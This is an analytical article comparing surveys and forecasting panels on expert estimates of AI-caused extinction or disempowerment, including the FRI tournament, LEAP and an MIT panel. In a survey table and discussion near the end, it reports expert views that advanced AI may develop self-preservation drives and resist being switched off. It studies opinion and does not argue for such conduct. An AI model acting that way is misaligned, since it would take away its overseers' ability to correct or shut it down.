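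Researchers can expect both large benefits and large risks from AI, so the 87% doesn't measure how many of them think AI is safe. That combination seems to be common. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, Bao and colleagues classed 40.9% as seeing both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

Employers made some difference to what people wrote. Hype worried 7% of researchers in companies and 4% of those in universities, and jobs worried 9% and 7%. Environmental damage came up in about 2% of university answers and almost none from companies, whose researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. Yet the share naming existential risk was about 3% in both places, according to the main coder, Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

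Whether respondents thought AGI was inevitable mattered more. Overall, 51% agreed that it is and 24% disagreed, though each person decided what AGI meant. Those who agreed were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and much less likely to worry about hype (2% versus 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The team compared answers by gender, employer and three attitudes, and called a difference significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If they tested all 51 codes against all five variables, about 13 of the 255 comparisons would pass that test by chance alone. The employer difference on hype is far too strong to be due to chance, but the two-point difference on jobs could be.

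### What the coders counted as existential risk

O'Donovan and colleagues write that only "3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks", but that figure depends on which answers the coders counted as "existential risk". Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the codes and writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

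One answer under "disempowerment" was "Eventual disempowerment of humans as the agency, capability, and generality of AI systems increases". That is close to the outcome described in ESPAI's extinction questions, but it does not appear to count towards the 3.4%. An answer under "safety" was that AGI is approaching "but we are not ready", which may or may not have meant extinction.

The shares for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12.0%. Because one answer could receive several codes, the share that mentioned at least one of the five could be anywhere from 4.0%, if the codes overlapped completely, to 12.0%, if they never did. The shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them, so those codes rarely occurred together.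 The same proportion of overlap among the first five codes would put their combined share at about 11%, but fears of losing control and of extinction probably occur together more often, which would make the share lower.

The wider group includes answers that may not be about extinction. One answer under "alignment and control" was about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not be aligned with our interests, which could describe a bank or a hospital. Merging codes also increases the share for other worries. Misinformation, manipulation, low-quality AI content and the difficulty of telling AI from humans add up to 12.5%. Existential risk ranks sixteenth with the codes as published. With broader codes, worry about advanced AI in general could plausibly rank near the top, though still well behind downstream use.

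The codes also sort answers partly by cause, not by how bad the result would be. In *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the news site Axios reports that it asked almost every AI leader it spoke to in private which AI risk worried them most. Almost all named a killer pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. The UCL coders would presumably have filed that under "malicious use", along with fraud and online trolling, while ESPAI's general question would include it if the pathogen were deadly enough. Karanam notes that few of the UCL respondents who wrote about misuse described a particular use, so it is unclear how many had a catastrophe in mind.

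### Which worry comes first and how likely it is

Even with perfect coding, the UCL share and the ESPAI median could differ, because UCL measured which worry a person puts first, while ESPAI measured how likely a person thinks an event is.

Suppose a computer-vision researcher took both surveys in 2024. She thinks there is a 95% chance that fake videos will distort elections in the next few years, a 60% chance that AI will put many of her neighbours out of work, and a 10% chance that AI advances will one day cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. In the UCL survey, she gives her biggest worry as "fake videos in elections", because she expects it soon and knows how easy they are to make. The coders file her answer under misinformation. In ESPAI, she puts the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10%, which is the 2024 median. If all researchers answered as she did,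 the UCL share for existential risk would be 0% and the ESPAI median would be 10%.

Researchers can also worry most about an outcome they think is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% but finds the thought unbearable would count toward UCL's 3.4%, even though their estimate is well below the ESPAI median. Axios describes the pathogen that AI leaders fear most as plausible but not likely.

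A low share of answers to the UCL survey's open question doesn't imply a lack of concern. Only 8.8% of answers were about misinformation, but 77% of researchers ticked it when they could choose as many harms as they liked, according to Tech Brew. The 3.4% figure for extinction therefore doesn't show that nearly all researchers are unconcerned about it. ESPAI respondents had everyday worries too. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that 71% of those in the 2023 round warned that AI could widen economic inequality.

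A 10% chance of losing eight billion lives means an average of 800 million deaths, which ought to worry the imaginary researcher more than fake videos do. Her answers are partly understandable, because the question has no deadline and covers more than death, and people tend to worry about things they can picture and do something about. But her 10% may also just mean "unlikely, but worth mentioning". The UCL answers are mild evidence of this, but they are not conclusive because UCL did not ask for probabilities and the two surveys reached different samples of researchers.

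A panel run by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoids the problem of different samples because the same experts both rated risks and named their top concerns. In late 2025, 272 experts on AI and its risks estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage. They gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest probability, 21.5%, and false information 12.8%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. But when they named their top three concerns, slightly more of them chose disinformation (22.1%) than dangerous capabilities (21.6%), according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. So a group of experts can consider one risk much more likely to become catastrophic than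 another and still name both as top concerns about equally often.

O'Donovan and colleagues would prefer surveys not to ask researchers for probabilities. They argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and so hides how uncertain and divided they are. That criticism is fair when a median is quoted alone, but less fair to the full results, which show a very wide spread. The answers to O'Donovan and colleagues' own question show a great variety of worries, but not how serious or likely the respondents think they are.

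### Smaller surveys

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a 24-researcher panel's report on the future of AI research, and 475 people replied. According to AAAI (2025), 67% were mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research and 53% were in North America. About a fifth were students. TechRepublic's *How Can AI Be Used Safely?* reports that 75% chose misinformation when asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 58.75% chose privacy and 49.38% chose responsibility. People could evidently choose more than one, since the shares total well over 100%. The 75% is close to UCL's 77% for the same worry.

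The AAAI percentages are less reliable than they look because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example. The decimals for the ethical challenges match a group of 160 (79 out of 160 is 49.38%), so perhaps only a third of the 475 respondents answered those questions, and they were probably the ones most interested in ethics.

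AAAI respondents also answered questions about AGI. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. That forecast dates from early 2025 at the latest, before the advances of 2026. When asked to choose, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This is another priority, and someone who gives extinction a probability of zero could easily share it.

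Two small surveys from late 2026 are more recent. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 37.9% saw human misuse as the greatest danger of the next ten years, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. More than half wanted to slow (39.2%) or pause (15.7%) the development of the most advanced systems.

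Most of the difference between the 20.4% and UCL's 3.4% could come from the format rather than from growing fear of uncontrolled AI, because a few broad options produce larger shares than 51 narrow codes. Even the widest grouping of the UCL codes reaches only 12%, so fear may also have grown somewhat, but the 20.4% is only 21 of 103 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and this was probably not a random sample. The survey also came weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the news.

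The survey is useful mainly because the same people answered both kinds of question. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* Even if everyone who chose misalignment as their top worry was among them, at least a fifth of the sample gave a probability that high and put another danger first. Many of these people may expect the catastrophe to come from misuse, or more than ten years from now, which would make their answers consistent.

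In November, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. Those three answers alone would add about four percentage points to a mean across 50 people, so an average would depend heavily on whom the newspaper asked.

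A third group told Svenska Dagbladet that far too little is known to make an estimate. ESPAI respondents who hold that view have to skip the question or enter a number, and in 2023 nearly everyone entered one. Some of them would probably have declined to estimate if the questionnaire had offered that option.

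## Forecasting panels and the choice of experts

A forecasting tournament demands much more work from participants than a survey like ESPAI. The organisers set a date for each event and word the question so that a stranger could later check whether it happened. Forecasters write down their reasons, read one another's, argue, and revise their numbers over weeks or months. They can win money for accuracy, which gives them some reason to say what they believe instead of what sounds impressive. A forecasting panel is a less demanding version in which the same people regularly answer new sets of questions.

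### The 2022 tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on human extinction, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate. The others were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. Those forecasts were mostly about politics and economics over a year or two.

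"Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people would survive, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity would die within five years. Neither definition covers disempowerment, which ESPAI's extinction questions include.

Forecasters could not collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and few would wait until 2100 to collect one for any other forecast. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The idea is that if everyone else is trying hard to find the truth, a forecaster can best predict their answers by doing the same. Forecasters could also win prizes for well-argued written reasons.

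Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Both groups thought extinction by 2030 very unlikely, with medians of 0.02% for the experts and 0.0001%, or one in a million, for the superforecasters.

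People sometimes confuse these figures with the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, which were 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The 3% figure should also be attributed to the AI experts. It is the median of only 29 answers, while the 0.38% is the median of answers from 88 superforecasters.

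Months of debate did little to close the gap. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even with money on offer for persuading others. The format may be partly responsible. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that his teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. The institute later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%.

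The two groups were much closer on how to allocate resources. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending. So two people can agree that AI should get the largest share of extra funding even if one thinks extinction from AI is eight times less likely than the other does.

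Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, below that of the superforecasters as a whole, but this group had only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Their higher scores don't necessarily mean they are better at predicting future events.

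There are also doubts about the tournament's experts. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and a reader of the report noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, as saying that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he had met only a small fraction of the participants. The "AI experts" were probably closer to Field's safety researchers than to the authors whom ESPAI invites.

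### Checking the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. The institute calls this "performance parity" in its announcement of the full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

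Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

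Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

The experts' better forecasts on four AI benchmarks are weak evidence that they understand AI better or that their 3% deserves more trust. The benchmarks all rose together, so anyone who expected fast progress in general would have done well on all four. The experts did worse on the climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. In both fields the experts expected faster technological progress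 than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen.

The institute also found no link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-run risk, including the risk of extinction. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

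### LEAP and its 2026 forecasts

The tournament's AI figures date from October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which uses monthly surveys to track what experts, superforecasters and the public believe about AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). At launch the expert panel consisted of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. LEAP therefore defines an AI expert much more broadly than ESPAI or the tournament. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

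Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

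The same wave included a question about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on almost all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Because that year applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives, the forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

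Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered harm from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

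The superforecasters, who as a group had been less worried than the experts in 2022, gave a higher probability than the experts. The two results are consistent, because an accident that kills 50 people is far less severe than the end of the world. Both groups were still mostly optimistic about AI. In Wave 8, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The public expected less good from AI and also gave lower odds of a major accident, perhaps because many people expect AI to matter less.

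Panellists forecast the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress, and by 2100 at 2% and 10%. The institute describes this as a fivefold increase, which is true for both dates, but the forecasts for 2030 differed more than twelvefold, at 0.08% and 1%.

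The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without any assumption about speed, the experts gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts had given 12% by 2100 for nearly the same event. The newer expert median was less than half as high, even though AI had advanced faster than almost anyone in the tournament expected. A change in who the institute asked explains the drop more simply than a change in experts' views would. The tournament had recruited people who study threats to humanity, while LEAP also recruited economists, computer scientists and policy staff.

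### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute made a mistake in reporting one of LEAP's first results. In the summer of 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. The institute reported these estimates as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

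Suppose that two panellists both answer 23% for the rapid scenario. One is certain that progress by 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the second panellist's answer is also a probability of rapid progress, and even that panellist's best answer depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best answer is 23%, the probability-weighted average of the possible vote shares, but if the penalty equals the size of the error, the best answer is 0%, the median.

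Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the problem in November 2025. A post there, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, explains that someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario will answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% confident in that prediction. The institute had already agreed to describe the scenarios only as the best match to reality. It then rewrote the sentence to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

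The institute deserves credit for its quick correction, but the old version is still easy to repeat. It would be seriously misleading if combined with Wave 9, because someone might take 23% as the chance of rapid progress and use it to weight the 10% risk of catastrophe. The AGI question in Wave 8 also relies on a future vote of the panel, but it avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will vote a given way.

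### How the choice of experts moves the answer

In February 2026, attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest matched the median answer from researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round.

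The organisers noted that people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it deserves their time. One critic in the same field complained that the summit had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, had given them memos arguing for those ideas, and had then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the 25% figure is a good measure of what the attendees thought, but it is poor evidence of opinion in any wider group.

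The figure is not strictly about AI, because the question did not specify a cause. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the effects of technology more broadly, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

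The MIT panel that rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025 included risk managers at banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and professors, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the experts answered in three rounds, using the Delphi method. After each round, they saw the others' anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own. They rated only the risks they knew about.

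These experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five kinds of risk were still above 10%, and all 24 had at least a 5% chance. These estimates are far higher than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, mostly because MIT set a lower threshold for a catastrophe, which $100 billion in losses was enough to meet. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five years at that rate would pass $100 billion, with or without AI. An expert who added up losses over the whole period could therefore rate a risk as catastrophic without imagining any single disaster.

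Even so, the MIT panel seems more worried than LEAP's. LEAP's threshold for a major harm event is only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion, and its experts' medians imply a roughly 15% chance of one by 2031 (a 62% chance that it happens by 2050, times a one-in-four chance that it comes that early). The MIT experts gave 21.5% to dangerous AI capabilities alone. This may be because MIT counted intangible harms that LEAP did not, such as damage to democracy, or because its panel contains more people whose job is to think about risks.

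The MIT figures also cover 24 risks separately and cannot be added to give one overall risk. The chance that at least one of these risks becomes catastrophic must be at least 21.5%, the highest single figure, so NDTV was wrong to report that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, so the answers do not show where between 21.5% and 85% it lies.

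In September 2026 the institute started a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which uses four leading AI models as its panel and shows their median forecast. On 10 September the median was a 12.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100, more than twice the LEAP experts' figure. For 2050 it was 6%, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' training data presumably include many of the human forecasts, so their agreement or disagreement with human forecasters is hard to interpret.

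| Date | Who answered | Event | Horizon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | 29 AI experts in the tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| June–October 2022 | 88 superforecasters in the tournament | Same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| June–October 2022 | 30 AI experts in the tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| June–October 2022 | 88 superforecasters in the tournament | Same | 2100 | 2.13% |
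| October 2023 | 655 AI researchers in ESPAI | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Late 2025 | MIT panel, those with relevant expertise | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| February 2026 | 59 safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% (2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid) |
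| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 62% |
| September 2026 | Four AI models | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |

All the answers are medians unless marked. The last column varies so much that someone could truthfully cite experts for either a frightening number or a soothing one. The rows about the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 are the fairest to compare, because the event and date are nearly the same. In those rows, the medians for human respondents range from about 2% to 12%, and the group that answered seems to matter more than the year of the survey.

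### Do the forecasts rest on any special knowledge?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these extinction figures. In September 2026 they republished an essay from two years earlier, with a new introduction, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They object that no tested model or method lies behind a probability of extinction from AI, though most readers assume one does. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead or oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

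*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does with accidents by similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to use theory. Astronomers can estimate the odds of an asteroid impact far larger than any on record from physics and from how frequency falls with size among thousands of small impacts. Nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants had written and found speculation that anyone might offer, with no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" behind it.

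They also argue that one cannot tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster is perfect and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better.

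The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the mix of questions. The fault shows much sooner if the cautious forecaster is asked only about very unlikely events. If they say 1% for each of 300 unrelated events, and 1% is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Telling one in ten thousand from one in a million would take far more questions, but it is feasible to test whether someone habitually says 1% when they should say almost zero. This would still not prove that the skill carries over to AI, so the lack of similar past events is the better argument.

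The 2025 accuracy check supports part of their case. The most accurate forecasters did not lean towards one view of extinction, as they should have if being right about the near future were a guide to the distant future. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they allow people to see who predicts AI progress well. That is an advantage, but so far it has not helped anyone choose between the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

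Tournament participants had special knowledge relevant to part of these forecasts. They beat educated members of the public by a wide margin on near-term questions, and they knew something about how fast things change, which bears on whether and when very powerful AI will exist. But they lacked knowledge of the last step, from powerful AI to the death of nearly everyone, and most of the disagreement that matters for policy is about that step.

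The accuracy check also weakens two of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. In 2024 they wrote that anyone who trusts the numbers should prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because forecasting experts had outperformed subject experts in earlier research. In this tournament the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were less accurate on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also give several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the appeal of forecasting to people who already worry about AI. They set aside reasons for the opposite error because they think people who want to restrict AI should carry the burden of proof. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and LEAP's experts consider a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Forecasters who expected slow progress may have underestimated the risk for that reason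 alone.

A reader of the 2024 essay commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either. The essay recommends policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether they should also do some good if the risk is high. The reader's point seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the risk estimates.

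Forecasters could try to build a record of small AI disasters, like the astronomers' record of small impacts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees this as an advantage of the new dashboard, which includes forecasts of losses far smaller than a tenth of humanity. People can observe small disasters and might learn something from them about large ones. LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion works in the same way. But no law connects a cyberattack that costs $100 billion to one that ends civilisation in the way that physics connects small asteroids to large ones. A good forecasting record on the small events would show who understands AI accidents, but it would take some years to build up. Until then, a remark Harford quotes from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton fairly describes the extinction figures. Hinton called a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody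 really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

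## Explanations for the disagreement among experts

Safety researchers give much higher estimates of the chance of extinction than superforecasters and most other machine-learning researchers do. If nobody knows how to estimate that chance, answers should vary widely, but this does not explain why they vary by group. The groups have read different things, picture the future differently, and have different careers and employers. Any of these differences could be the reason.

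### Familiarity with safety research

Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the safety research than from disagreeing with it. Field's survey went mainly to NeurIPS authors, and its 111 respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Share of all who agreed |
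|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
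| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

Field found that the answers form two clusters. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that someone can always switch it off, and that others overstate the risks. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group would also like AGI sooner.

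The clusters group beliefs and do not divide respondents neatly into two camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. That threshold is fairly low, so many respondents must hold some beliefs from each cluster.

To measure familiarity, Field asked experts how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that intelligent systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. At least 37% of the experts had heard of the term, rather than the 21% given in Field's abstract. The paper's table shows that 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew it a little, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The true share who had heard of it is therefore above 37%, unless nobody chose "heard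 of it".

People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation). The difference looks bigger for another term, "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). Only 15% of those who knew it thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew the term, so the 15% is probably four people.

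A handful of safety researchers may account for much of this. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13 ÷ 7, for example), so there were probably seven of them. Most were from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, an AI safety programme that also funded the study. If those seven knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, and knowledge of it was unrelated to opinion among everyone else, the correlation in the whole sample would still be about −0.2 by a rough calculation, because the seven differ so much from the rest in both knowledge and opinion.

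Even a solid correlation would leave the direction of cause open, as in ESPAI, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to learn the vocabulary. Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor test of whether someone knows the idea. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but about half expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what the concept predicts. Safety researchers and academics differed by only 0.36 points on that statement, but by far more on whether an off switch would work and how distant AGI is.

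The survey also found that worried respondents knew slightly less than others about standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue that their concern comes from unfamiliarity with how the systems work. Field instead suggests that they are thinking about future systems, not existing ones. That seems reasonable, but sceptics could defend their own unfamiliarity with safety terms in the same way.

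Field ran one test in which the direction of cause is clear. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the very different passages had similar effects. Five minutes of reading may be too little to change people's opinions.

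### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute exposed sceptics to much more debate in a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI argued for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them.

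The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one group from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent. On these calls, they tried to summarise each other's views and think of questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

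By the end, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, but the sceptics' median risk estimate had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Even that small convergence had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the response to AI from governments and the public, which was growing quickly in the months after the release of GPT-4.

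The organisers picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap is not a finding. But the gap barely closed, which is much better evidence against the familiarity explanation than Field's survey is for it, at least for people like these. It is weaker evidence about machine-learning researchers who have never looked at the subject, since most of the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters, not AI specialists.

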